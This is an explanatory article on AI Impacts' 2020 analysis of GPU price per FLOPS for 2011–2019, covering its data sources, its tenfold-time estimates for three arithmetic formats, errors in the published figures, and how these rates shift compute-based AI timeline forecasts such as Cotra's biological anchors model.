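# GPU price per FLOPS, 2011–2019: Asya Bergal's AI Impacts analysis and its use in AI forecasts

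## Computing power per dollar and its measurement before 2019

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that carries out many arithmetic operations at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips later became the main hardware for training AI systems. Training takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, so the price of that arithmetic limits how large a system anyone can afford to build. People who forecast AI have therefore tried to measure how fast the price is falling. Later work often cites *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written primarily by Asya Bergal for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. AI Impacts estimated that computing was becoming ten times cheaper about every 17 years for one common kind of arithmetic, every 10 years for a second and every 5 years for a third. Earlier estimates varied about as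 widely.

### What the price of a GPU buys

GPUs suit neural networks because drawing the polygons of a video game requires multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and so does most of the work of training a network. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts on hardware and AI forecasts, the partial results of a matrix multiplication do not depend on one another, so a chip with many parallel units can compute them at the same time. A general-purpose processor (CPU) is more flexible but much less efficient at this. AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, ran on GPUs, and the field then adopted them.

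A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation). FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of these operations a chip can do per second. A chip's price per FLOPS is its price divided by its FLOPS. The inverse, FLOPS per dollar, is its price-performance.

Most studies calculate a chip's speed from its specifications instead of timing it on real programs. This theoretical peak performance is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each unit finishes per clock tick, times the ticks per second. Nvidia's Tesla K40m has 15 blocks of 64 units for one type of arithmetic. Each unit finishes two operations per tick, and the clock runs at 745 million ticks per second, so the chip's peak for that arithmetic is 1.43 trillion FLOPS. Real programs seldom reach the peak, partly because the units spend time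 waiting for data.

Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Single precision (FP32) uses 32 bits and keeps about seven decimal digits, while half precision (FP16) uses 16 bits and keeps about three. Fewer bits make arithmetic faster because multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. FP32 carries 24 significant binary digits and FP16 carries 11, so a simple multiplier circuit forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products for FP32 and 11 × 11 = 121 for FP16. FP16 numbers also take up half the memory. Half precision became popular in deep learning because it is precise enough for that work.

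A fused multiply-add (FMA) multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. Matrix multiplication consists of long chains of FMAs. Nvidia's Volta chips introduced Tensor Cores, parts of the chip that perform only FMAs. A Volta GPU has 640 Tensor Cores, each performing 64 FMAs per clock cycle, for a theoretical peak of up to 125 trillion FLOPS.

A single GPU can therefore have three quite different prices per FLOPS. Our World in Data charts the single-precision figure in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) and warns that modern AI training usually runs on faster, lower-precision arithmetic, so the chart may understate how much computing power a dollar buys in practice.

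"Price" can also mean either the release price, which the maker suggests at launch, or the active price, which shops and resellers ask at some later date. The active price is often lower, though a shortage can raise it. Forecasters usually want to know the price of the cheapest computing, not of the average card, so some studies split the data into short periods, such as ten days, and keep only the lowest price per FLOPS in each. AI Impacts used such a running minimum in 2020.

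### Converting between rates

Authors report the same trend as a yearly percentage, a doubling time or a tenfold time, and the conversions are easy to get wrong. Suppose the price per FLOPS falls by a fraction d every year. After t years a FLOPS costs (1 − d)^t of what it cost at the start. Setting that equal to one tenth and solving for t gives the tenfold time:

tenfold time = −1 / log10(1 − d)

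Setting it equal to one half gives the doubling time of price-performance, which is log10(2), or 0.301, of the tenfold time.

A yearly fall in the price of computing corresponds to a larger percentage rise in FLOPS per dollar. If the price falls 17% a year, computing that costs $100 now will cost $83 in a year, so $100 will then buy 100/83 = 1.205 times as much, a rise of about 20%. At that rate, FLOPS per dollar grows tenfold in 12.4 years. Mistaking the 17% for the growth rate of FLOPS per dollar gives 14.7 years instead. The error is larger for faster trends, since a 50% fall in price is a 100% rise in FLOPS per dollar.

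| Tenfold time (years) | Doubling time (years) | Yearly fall in price | Yearly rise in FLOPS per dollar | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 44% | 78% | 316-fold |
| 5 | 1.5 | 37% | 58% | 100-fold |
| 7.7 | 2.3 | 26% | 35% | 20-fold |
| 10 | 3.0 | 21% | 26% | 10-fold |
| 12 | 3.6 | 17% | 21% | 7-fold |
| 16 | 4.8 | 13% | 15% | 4-fold |

### Why forecasters wanted the number

The amount of computation in a training run is the money spent on it divided by the price per unit of computation. It can grow because hardware gets cheaper or because spending rises, and only spending has an obvious ceiling. Better algorithms also contribute by getting more out of each operation. Physical computation multiplied by that gain is effective compute, which Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines projects.

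In 2018 the AI company OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months since AlexNet. At that rate, it grows tenfold every 0.97 years. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey asked how long anyone could pay for this growth. Carey used two figures from AI Impacts for the fall in the price of computing, tenfold every 4 years (the long-run trend) and tenfold every 12 years (the recent one). Both are far slower than the growth in computation, so Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

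At that rate, spending would rise from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, to $200 billion in 5 to 6 years. Carey treated this sum, 1% of US GDP, as the most a government might spend, by analogy with the Manhattan Project. A technology company with $20 billion to spend would reach its limit after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computing a further thousand times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years, which gave Carey an outer limit of ten years.

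Carey's footnotes contain a small error, using 0.97 in place of 1/0.97. Cost grows by 1/0.97 − 1/T powers of ten per year, where T is the number of years prices take to fall tenfold. With this corrected, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reaches $200 billion in about 4.5 to 5.5 years. The argument still holds, but its dates move a few months earlier.

The hardware trend matters little to this part of the forecast. Changing the time it takes computing power per dollar to grow tenfold from 4 years to 12 shifts the government's deadline by about a year, because on these numbers cheaper hardware supplied only 8% to 24% of the growth (counted in powers of ten) and spending supplied the rest. Once spending hits its ceiling, growth in physical computation has to come mainly from cheaper hardware. Over a decade, the gain from hardware would be 316-fold at the 4-year rate and sevenfold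 at the 12-year rate.

Writers drew both pessimistic and optimistic conclusions about AI from the same figures. Ben Garfinkel argued in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if computation had grown faster than people thought, they had overestimated both how much progress each unit of computation produced and how long the growth could last. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 forum post, was more hopeful. It predicted that projects would reach the computation of a human brain within a few years, after which costs would halve roughly every 4 years, slowly allowing more actors to take part. The halving time was based on AI Impacts' estimate that costs fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

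### The estimates before the 2020 study

The long-run figure of 4 years for a tenfold increase in computing performance per dollar comes from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared four datasets. The economist William Nordhaus had found growth of about 80% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, or tenfold every 4 years. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber found the same pace for 2000 to 2014. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold increase every 3.5 years in the most recent part of their data, and a table on Wikipedia showed one about every 4 years over half a century.

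This agreement is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus and the Muehlhauser–Rieber study are not independent, because both drew on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec had collected. The recent figures, except those in the Wikipedia table, were also in instructions per second or a similar mixed unit, not FLOPS. AI Impacts called the table dubious because half an hour of searching failed to substantiate its 2015 entry, which was less than a tenth of any price the group had found itself. For FLOPS since the 1940s, AI Impacts preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's much slower estimate of a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2.

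A tenfold error hardly shows in a series that rises by fourteen orders of magnitude, but it can hide all the change in the last five years. In *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), AI Impacts set out to check whether the long-term trend still held, which required better data that was hard to find. It settled on GPUs, which were cheaper per FLOPS than CPUs, supercomputers or rented cloud machines, and used two sources.

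The first dataset contained specifications and launch prices, mostly from Wikipedia. Plotted over time, single-precision performance per dollar seemed to have risen by between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten, which gives the range of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold increase. AI Impacts read these rates off the graph rather than fitting a curve. It assumed that real performance falls short of the theoretical peak by a roughly constant factor, in which case the shortfall would not affect the trend.

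The second source was Passmark, a website that ranks GPUs by its own speed test and lists current prices. AI Impacts collected old copies of Passmark's page of the fifty best-value GPUs. The very best entries varied erratically from year to year, which suggested errors, so AI Impacts used the 95th percentile instead. That series fitted an exponential well, doubling every 3.7 years and growing tenfold about every 12 years.

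Two sources with different prices and different measures of speed thus gave compatible answers, which counts in their favour. However, AI Impacts acknowledged that its researchers had found many of their mistakes by tracing the causes of unbelievable results, a method that misses errors that give believable results.

Neither series showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017. Either progress had slowed from a tenfold gain every 4 years to one every 12 before the data began, or the apparent slowdown came from a change in measurement. Katja Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, thought the second explanation was probably wrong, but acknowledged an unresolved inconsistency. Despite the slow growth, GPU prices were often far lower than the old trends predicted. That could mean there was a period of faster progress in between, or that the conversion between measures of performance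 was wrong.

In 2018 the Median Group, another research group, produced one of the faster estimates. According to Epoch AI's 2022 study *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the group found that single-precision FLOPS per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or grew tenfold every 5 years. Epoch also found problems in the Median Group's estimates and told the group, which corrected them. Epoch's tables give only the 1.5-year value and do not indicate whether it predates the correction. When Epoch reused the group's list of 223 GPUs, it excluded cards from before 2006 because it could not confirm their speeds from data sheets and because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. The 1.5-year figure is therefore poor evidence that progress was fast.

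Two groups could look at the same kind of chip and the same number format and differ by more than a factor of two. Changing the number format could matter even more. In the 2017 Wikipedia data, double-precision (64-bit) performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then got markedly worse, and some processors were up to 32 times slower at double precision than at single precision. AI Impacts guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing double precision for single precision, and set the double-precision figures aside. But by 2018 Nvidia was giving chip space to half precision and Tensor Cores, so single precision might have been sacrificed in turn. It was therefore unclear whether the fall in the price of computing had really slowed, or whether the answer depended on which operations and prices one counted.

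## The AI Impacts analysis: prices, processors and results

In its 2020 study, AI Impacts tracked GPU release prices and active prices per FLOPS for single-precision, half-precision and half-precision fused multiply-add (FMA) arithmetic. It used theoretical peak speeds and converted all prices to 2019 dollars with the US consumer price index.

### Where the prices came from

The researchers took release prices largely from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD cards and from TechPowerUp, a hardware database. They added cards that turned up in searches for "popular GPUs" and "popular deep learning GPUs". The list omits many popular cards because the researchers could not find both a price and a speed for them.

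The trend depends only on the cheapest card per FLOPS at each date, so a gap in the list matters only if the missing card was cheaper than every listed card at that date. The lowest release price on the list, from 2017, was $0.03 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOPS) at single precision. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a cheaper GPU, and after two months nobody had claimed the money. This was a weak test, and it covered only the record low, while the slope depends just as much on the low points of earlier years.

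Active prices came from Passmark, a speed-test website the group had also used in 2017. This time the researchers scraped the price histories of individual cards, collecting 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. They took each card's peak speed from TechPowerUp instead of using Passmark's own test. When a Passmark name could mean either of two cards, such as "Radeon R9 290X / 390X", they generally assumed the older or slower one. No ambiguous card ended up among the lowest prices.

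AI Impacts checked Passmark against a dataset from the data-sharing site Kaggle, which held 319,147 price points for 284 GPUs from 2013 to 2018, scraped from price-comparison sites. Baselight's *Ethereum Effect Impact On PC Parts Prices* (2018) appears to be a copy, and describes a three-month university project that its maker has since abandoned. Some of the Kaggle prices are plainly wrong, including very low ones for FirePro S7150 cards sold in 2014, two years before that card came out.

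When AI Impacts plotted the two datasets together, the Passmark points for 2013 to 2018 looked roughly like a subset of the Kaggle points. This suggests that Passmark recorded shop prices accurately. It is weaker evidence that those shops' prices were typical, since the comparison sites probably drew on the same merchants.

### From price points to a trend

The Passmark data contained blips in which a card briefly sold for very little. Spot checks suggested that these were single cards or small batches, which have no bearing on what a large buyer of computing would pay. AI Impacts filtered them out and fitted a trend in four steps:

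1. Divide each price by the card's peak speed to get a price per FLOPS.
2. Split the data into periods of 10 days for single precision, or 30 days for half precision, where data were sparser.
3. Discard the cheapest 5% of the points in each period and keep the lowest price among the rest.
4. Fit an exponential curve to the resulting series of minimums.

If the points were spread evenly, each ten-day period would hold about 118, and step 3 would discard six. AI Impacts calls what remains the "95th-percentile" price. For release prices, it skipped the 5% cut and used the running minimum.

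Fitting an exponential here means drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the prices. If p(t) is the price per FLOPS after t years and T is the tenfold time, the line is

log10 p(t) = log10 p(0) − t / T

and the slope gives T. Working with logarithms also means that a 10% error counts equally in 2012, when prices were high, and in 2019, when they were low.

A straight line fitted the unlogged prices about as well as an exponential did. AI Impacts chose the exponential because computing prices had usually followed one. The choice barely affects the description of 2011 to 2020 but greatly affects any forecast. A straight line from $0.10 per GFLOPS in March 2011 to $0.03 in January 2020 reaches zero in late 2023, while an exponential through the same two points gives $0.018 at that date. The history of computing prices clearly makes the exponential the more sensible curve to extend,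 though nine years of GPU prices could not distinguish the two.

### The tenfold times

All figures in the table are in years. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the active-price estimates.

| Arithmetic | Release prices | Active prices | Interval | Active prices to end of 2016 | Headline estimate | Doubling time at headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | 16 | 17 | 5.1 |
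| Half precision | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 | 8 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Half-precision FMA | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | – | 5 | 1.5 |

The single-precision series start in November 2007 for release prices and March 2011 for active prices. The half-precision series start in September 2014 and January 2015. All of them end in January 2020, so the faster half-precision trends are based on about five years of data.

AI Impacts based its headline figure on active prices because release prices don't reflect later discounts. For example, AMD launched the Radeon HD 5850 at $259 in 2009, and by March 2011 it sold for $184.90. Buyers also keep choosing older cards once their prices fall.

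AI Impacts rounded its FMA estimate from 4.5 years to 5. Over a decade, the unrounded rate gives a 167-fold gain instead of a 100-fold one, so a forecaster who needs the FMA trend should probably use the unrounded figure.

Release prices and active prices give fairly similar results for half precision and FMAs. They differ more for single precision, where the price per FLOPS falls tenfold in 12.5 years using release prices and in 17 years using active prices. Part of this gap comes from the different starting dates. When the researchers restricted the release prices to 2011–2019, the tenfold time rose to 13.5 years. The 17-year figure is a little slower than the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts had estimated in 2017.

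That figure is easy to check by hand. The cheapest release price was about $0.135 per GFLOPS in early 2011. It reached $0.03 in 2017 and then stayed flat until January 2020. This is a 4.5-fold fall, or 0.653 powers of ten, in nine years:

9 / 0.653 = 13.8 years

The close match is partly luck, since $0.03 is rounded and anything from $0.025 to $0.035 would give a tenfold time between 12.3 and 15.4 years. The end date matters more than the rounding, because all of the fall had happened by 2017 and a study that stopped there would have found a tenfold time of roughly 9 to 11 years. AI Impacts did not conclude that the trend had slowed, because it saw a similar plateau between early 2009 and 2011.

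The low starting price in the active series probably explains most of the remaining gap. The cheapest active price in early 2011 was about $0.10 per GFLOPS, well below the cheapest release price, because shops had already discounted older cards. If active prices also ended near $0.03, they fell only 3.3-fold, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 16.9 years. AI Impacts checked that the low starting price was genuine by following the HD 5850, which dropped quickly from $259 to consistently below $200. If this explanation is right, the two series reflect much the same progress, but the active one starts after some of that progress had already lowered shop prices.

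The confidence intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. AI Impacts calculated them with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many random samples of the data and reports the range containing 95% of the results. This measures scatter within a dataset but does not account for errors that affect the whole dataset. According to AI Impacts, the single-precision tenfold time was about 12 years in the Kaggle data alone and about 16 in the combined data, both outside the interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years. The Kaggle data are unreliable, but their known error, a card recorded at too low a price in 2014, does not explain the faster trend. It lowers prices near the start of the series, which makes the later fall look slower.

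### Errors in the published figures

The study contains a few small errors, none of which affects its main result. A footnote gives the early 2011 prices as .000135 and .0001 "$ / FLOPS". The HD 5850 has a peak of 2,088 billion FLOPS, so at $0.0001 per FLOPS it would have cost $209 million. If the unit is dollars per million FLOPS, the price is $209, which is roughly $184.90 in 2011 adjusted to 2019 dollars.

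There is a more serious error in the half-precision figures from before the cryptocurrency boom. For 2015 and 2016, AI Impacts reports that prices fell 14% a year and would take about 8 years to fall tenfold. These figures are inconsistent, because a tenfold fall takes about 15 years at 14% a year, and reaching it in 8 years requires a fall of 25% a year. The summary table also gives 8 years. If the 14% is correct, half-precision prices fell more slowly before the boom than over the whole period, and the comparison does not support the conclusion AI Impacts drew from it.

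The single-precision figure for the same comparison has a smaller problem. AI Impacts describes the 16-year estimate as covering 2011 to 2016, but its footnote cites a spreadsheet cell labelled "2015 to 2016". The label may be wrong, but if it is right, this estimate is also based on only two years of data.

### The cryptocurrency boom

AI Impacts made the comparison because active prices rose in 2017. It attributed the rise to cryptocurrency miners buying GPUs, mainly because the timing fit and the same bump had appeared in its other GPU analyses.

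Reports from the time support this. PC Gamer's *Even without price gouging most Nvidia graphics cards cost more now* (2018) tracked the Amazon prices of Nvidia's GTX 10 cards, which were normal until mid-2017 and then rose as mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum grew rapidly. One version of the GTX 1060 launched at $200 and briefly cost over $700 from third-party sellers. A second and worse shortage followed in early 2018. Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect*, updated that February, reported that the prices of the GTX 1060 and 1070 and AMD's RX 570 and 580 had at least doubled. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2022), found that mining had contributed significantly to the growth of Nvidia's gaming revenue in its 2018 fiscal year, and that Nvidia had failed to disclose this.

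At a tenfold time of 17 years, a doubling in price cancels 5.1 years of progress, so a boom like this could easily distort a nine-year trend. It seems to have had little effect on the single-precision estimate, which rises only from 16 to 17 years when the data after 2016 are included. One reason is that the method uses the cheapest offer on any card, and price increases varied a good deal. Tom's Hardware found that low-end cards had not doubled in price, and PC Gamer found that Amazon's own prices had risen much less than those of third-party sellers, though Amazon was often out of stock. Prices also had until January 2020 to fall again.

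Mining is a less convincing explanation for the plateau in release prices, because a shortage after launch does not change those prices. Miners could still have affected later cards. PC Gamer argued that a company able to sell every chip it makes has less reason to release better, cheaper ones. The plateau could also have come from a change in what manufacturers were trying to improve, and the difference between the three tenfold times supports this explanation.

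### Why the three rates differ

Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts that the different kinds of arithmetic share limited space on a chip, so transistors used for half precision or Tensor Cores are not available for single precision. A manufacturer can therefore make one kind of arithmetic cheaper very quickly by giving it more of the chip, without improving the underlying technology. AI Impacts suggested that half precision had been "catching up" in this way.

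*NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) gives the peak speeds of Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, as 15.7 trillion FLOPS at single precision, 31.4 trillion at half precision and 125 trillion with Tensor Cores. The buyer pays one price for all three, so the price per FLOPS at half precision is half that at single precision, and the price with Tensor Cores is about an eighth.

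Among consumer cards, AMD's RX 580, launched in April 2017 at $199, offered single-precision performance at about $0.032 per GFLOPS. Nvidia's RTX 2060, launched in January 2019 at $349, cost $0.054 per GFLOPS, or 68% more. But the RTX 2060 also had Tensor Cores, which brought the price of half-precision FMAs down to $0.007 per GFLOPS. A single-precision index would therefore show the RTX 2060 as worse value, even though it was a large improvement for training neural networks.

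We can estimate the size of the catching-up effect from the published results. AI Impacts counted ordinary half-precision speed as FMA speed for cards without Tensor Cores, so its half-precision and FMA series differ only because of Tensor Core cards. The FMA series has a tenfold time of 4.5 years, which means a 13-fold fall, or 1.11 powers of ten, over the five years from January 2015. AI Impacts put the improvement from certain Tensor Core cards at about half a power of ten (roughly threefold), which is 45% of that fall. Without it, the remaining 0.61 powers of ten give a tenfold time of 8.2 years, fairly close to the 10 years for ordinary half precision.

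The lead of half precision over single precision is smaller still. In five years, half-precision prices fell by 0.50 powers of ten and single-precision prices by 0.29, a difference of 0.21. Some chips run half precision at the same speed as single precision, while others, such as the V100, run it twice as fast. Moving from the first kind to the second gains 0.30 powers of ten at once, so one such change among the cheapest cards would account for the whole difference.

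Nvidia's account of its progress fits this explanation. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports a 2023 talk in which Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, said that the speed of a single GPU at running trained AI models had grown 1,000-fold in ten years. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, and complex instructions, which include Tensor Core operations, a factor of 12.5. Skipping some of the zeros in a network contributed a factor of 2. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of 2.5, or 13% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The slides, Hot Chips' *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), show the largest early jump, about sixfold, between the P100 and the V100. These figures measure speed, not price, so they cannot confirm the times for a tenfold fall in price per FLOPS, but they show how much of the progress came from changing the arithmetic.

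Gains of this kind are limited, because a manufacturer can give Tensor Cores a larger share of the chip only until they fill it, and can halve the number of bits only a few times. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes four-bit numbers as usable for both training and running models, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. In 2020 further gains were still possible. Every GPU with half-precision units or Tensor Cores also carried single-precision units, and AI Impacts thought that half-precision operations could be much cheaper on a chip that did nothing else. So the 5-year rate could reasonably have continued for a while after 2020, but it is a poor guide to progress over several decades. The 10-year and 17-year rates are safer for that purpose, although single precision may have been losing chip space to the other formats, in which case the 17-year rate understates progress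 in the underlying technology.

### What the prices leave out

AI Impacts listed most of the study's weaknesses itself. All the active prices came in effect from Passmark, which seemed to use only Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and probably only their US sites. The researchers did not know whether Passmark recorded prices at irregular intervals or listed only the major changes, which would give too much weight to periods when prices moved quickly. They also did not know how many cards were for sale at each price, so they used the 5% cut as a rough substitute for knowing which offers were real. AI Impacts suggested that a better study would start from the fuller price-comparison data and find a principled way to remove the errors.

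The lack of bulk prices is probably the most serious gap for AI forecasting, since large AI developers do not buy their data-centre hardware on eBay. PC Gamer put the price of a V100 at roughly $15,000 in early 2018, or $0.12 per GFLOPS even with Tensor Cores, about 18 times the figure for the RTX 2060. Large customers may have negotiated discounts, and a data-centre card has features that a gaming card lacks. The trend would be the same in both markets if the ratio between their prices stayed constant, but the study does not show that it did.

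The study also excludes the cost of running a GPU and the price of renting one in the cloud. An RTX 2060 running continuously at its rated 160 watts for three years would use about $420 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the card cost. If electricity use per operation falls more slowly than the price of the hardware, so does the full cost of computing.

Finally, a growing gap between peak and real speed distorts the trend. AI Impacts quoted an engineer who knew of nobody coming close to the V100's advertised Tensor Core speed on a real task. The shortfall is small under good conditions. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018) measured large matrix multiplications at 90.2% of the Tensor Core peak and single precision close to its full peak. A 10% loss that affected only the Tensor Core cards would lengthen the FMA tenfold time from 4.5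 to about 4.7 years. If Tensor Cores sat idle for half of a training run while older units did not, the tenfold time would be about 6 years.

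## Computing prices in biological anchors and other AI timeline models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a draft report on when AI might become "transformative", meaning that its effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used "biological anchors", quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. The model then uses the price of computing to estimate the year in which someone could first afford that much computation.

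### How a price trend becomes a date

Cotra's estimate of the required computation is a probability distribution spanning more than 20 powers of ten. Its median is 10^35 FLOP using the algorithms of 2020, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study that builds on the model. Cotra compared this requirement with what the largest AI project could obtain:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

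The forecast date is the year in which the right-hand side reaches the requirement. In 2020 the right-hand side was very far short of it. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every 2.5 years until it hit 1% of US GDP. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every 2 to 3 years, and FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years. At first, the three factors would contribute about equally and together multiply effective compute by about 2.3 each year. Once spending reached its ceiling, cheaper hardware would account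 for nearly half of the growth in effective compute.

### From FLOPS per dollar to FLOP per dollar

AI Impacts measured how many operations per second a dollar buys, whereas Cotra's model needs the total number of operations. To convert one into the other, we have to assume how long a chip lasts and how much of its peak speed a real training run achieves (its utilisation):

FLOP per dollar = FLOPS per dollar × lifetime in seconds × utilisation

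At the record low of $0.03 per GFLOPS, a dollar buys 3.3 × 10^10 FLOPS. Running that hardware for three years (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) at Cotra's assumed utilisation of about one third gives about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, before electricity and hosting costs.

The same calculation gives quite different results for other hardware. The table uses one-third utilisation throughout and a three-year life for purchased chips.

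| Hardware | Price | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest card at single precision | $0.03 per GFLOPS | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| RTX 2060 with Tensor Cores | $0.007 per GFLOPS | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| V100 with Tensor Cores, bought | $0.12 per GFLOPS | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| V100 with Tensor Cores, rented | $1 per hour | 1.5 × 10^17 |

Cotra used the last of these, a rented V100. A rental price is convenient because it already includes electricity, hosting and the cloud company's profit, and here it is fairly close to the purchase price. The gap between the gaming card and the data-centre card is much larger. Prices would take 12 years to fall by that much at AI Impacts' half-precision rate, or 21 years at its single-precision rate. Counting electricity roughly halves the gap, because it would bring the RTX 2060 down to about 2 × 10^18 and hardly affects the far more expensive V100. Even then, a forecaster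 who started from gaming card prices would begin a decade or two ahead of one who started from cloud prices.

Cotra later found that the starting level had been too low. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the explanation from Cotra's 2022 update. The A100, which Nvidia released in late 2020, did 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the listed rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to perhaps a half. Together these corrections multiply to a factor of 6 to 13.5. Cotra's figure for 2025 rose 9.5-fold, from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, equivalent to eight years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time. Only the first correction could have shown up in a series of GPU prices like AI Impacts'.

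### Why Cotra expected prices to fall faster than they had

A doubling every 2.5 years is a tenfold gain every 8.3 years, about twice as fast as AI Impacts' single-precision trend. Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to level off by 2100 after growing by about six powers of ten, half as many as in the previous 60 years. At a constant 2.5-year doubling time, that growth would take only 50 years. Over the 80 years from 2020, it averages a tenfold gain every 13 years.

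Cotra contrasted the 2.5-year figure with the slower recent doubling time of about 3.5 years. The slowdown from 2008 to 2018 probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, and Cotra considered it more informative than older data. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so it made little sense to extend the slower ten-year trend over a period several times as long. The A100's improvement over the V100 also suggested a doubling time closer to 2 or 2.5 years.

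None of the reasons Hadshar quotes involves Bergal's analysis. Cotra and AI Impacts studied the same quantity, and later writers compared their results, but this doesn't show that the 2.5-year figure came from AI Impacts.

Cotra also listed specific improvements that could still be made. Lennart Heim summarised them in *Transformative AI and Compute* as five factors, to be multiplied together over roughly 20 years:

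- 3 from more efficient transistors
- 6 from designing chips specifically for deep learning
- 2 from spreading the industry's research costs over longer product cycles
- 2 from spreading the purchase price over a longer useful life
- 2 from economies of scale, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation

The product is 144, or a doubling every 2.8 years. This is a little slower than in Cotra's model, which would give a factor of 256 over the same period. Cotra thought unforeseen improvements or a new technology such as optical computing could add more, and these would have to make up the difference.

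Little on the list comes from better transistors, the traditional source of progress. On their own, they would make computing ten times cheaper only every 42 years. The factor of 6 combines a factor of 2 from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and a factor of 3 from cheaper communication, achieved by moving data around less. Cotra put communication at 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU. Cutting that to the cost of arithmetic would reduce the total by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5, so a factor of 3 requires communication to cost less than arithmetic. That may be possible, but it is somewhat optimistic.

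Two of the remaining factors depend on progress slowing down. If new chips are not much better than old ones, manufacturers can sell each design for longer and buyers have less reason to replace it. Heim concluded that hardware will first get better and then get cheaper. This is a reasonable argument against expecting prices to stop falling as soon as chip design stops improving. FLOP per dollar can also keep rising while FLOPS per dollar stays flat, because a chip used for six years instead of three performs twice as many operations for the same purchase price.

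Cotra had little confidence in these numbers, calling them the estimates in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Cotra had not interviewed hardware experts about them or read the industry's technical forecasts, and considered the price forecast much less reliable after about 2040. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that most of the work had gone into the distribution of required computation, and relatively little into prices, spending and algorithms.

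### How much the rate matters

If the price of computing falls tenfold every T years, a dollar buys 10^(25/T) times as much computing after 25 years. The gain is 30-fold, 316-fold and 100,000-fold at AI Impacts' three headline rates (single-precision, half-precision and FMA, respectively), and 1,024-fold at Cotra's rate. If budgets and algorithms do not change, a training run that costs a thousand times too much today becomes affordable after 51 years at the single-precision rate, 30 years at the half-precision rate, 15 years at the FMA rate and 25 years at Cotra's rate.

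In Cotra's model, budgets and algorithms also change, which makes the hardware trend less important. The dates below come from a simplified version of the model. It starts in 2025 with spending of $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and both spending and algorithmic efficiency double every 2.5 years. When spending reaches $200 billion in 2044, its growth slows to 3% a year. The simplified version doesn't cap hardware or algorithmic progress, so the latest dates are probably too early.

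| Price trend | Gain over 25 years | 10^30 FLOP affordable | 10^35 FLOP affordable | 10^38 FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in 17 years (single precision) | 30 | 2036 | 2058 | 2074 |
| Tenfold in 10 years (half precision) | 316 | 2035 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Doubling in 2.5 years (Cotra) | 1,024 | 2034 | 2050 | 2062 |
| Tenfold in 5 years (FMA) | 100,000 | 2033 | 2044 | 2053 |

For Cotra's median requirement of 10^35 FLOP, the simplified model gives 2050, the same median date Cotra gave in 2020. Using the slowest of AI Impacts' rates for the price trend delays this by eight years, and using the fastest brings it forward by six. The gap between the dates from the slowest and fastest rates is 3 years for the smallest training run and 21 for the largest. The price trend hardly matters if transformative AI needs relatively little computation, because rising budgets will pay for most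 of it, but it matters a lot if the requirement is so large that spending reaches its ceiling first.

The starting level also matters. Using Cotra's revised 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar moves the date from 2050 to 2046, about half the effect of switching from Cotra's rate to the single-precision rate.

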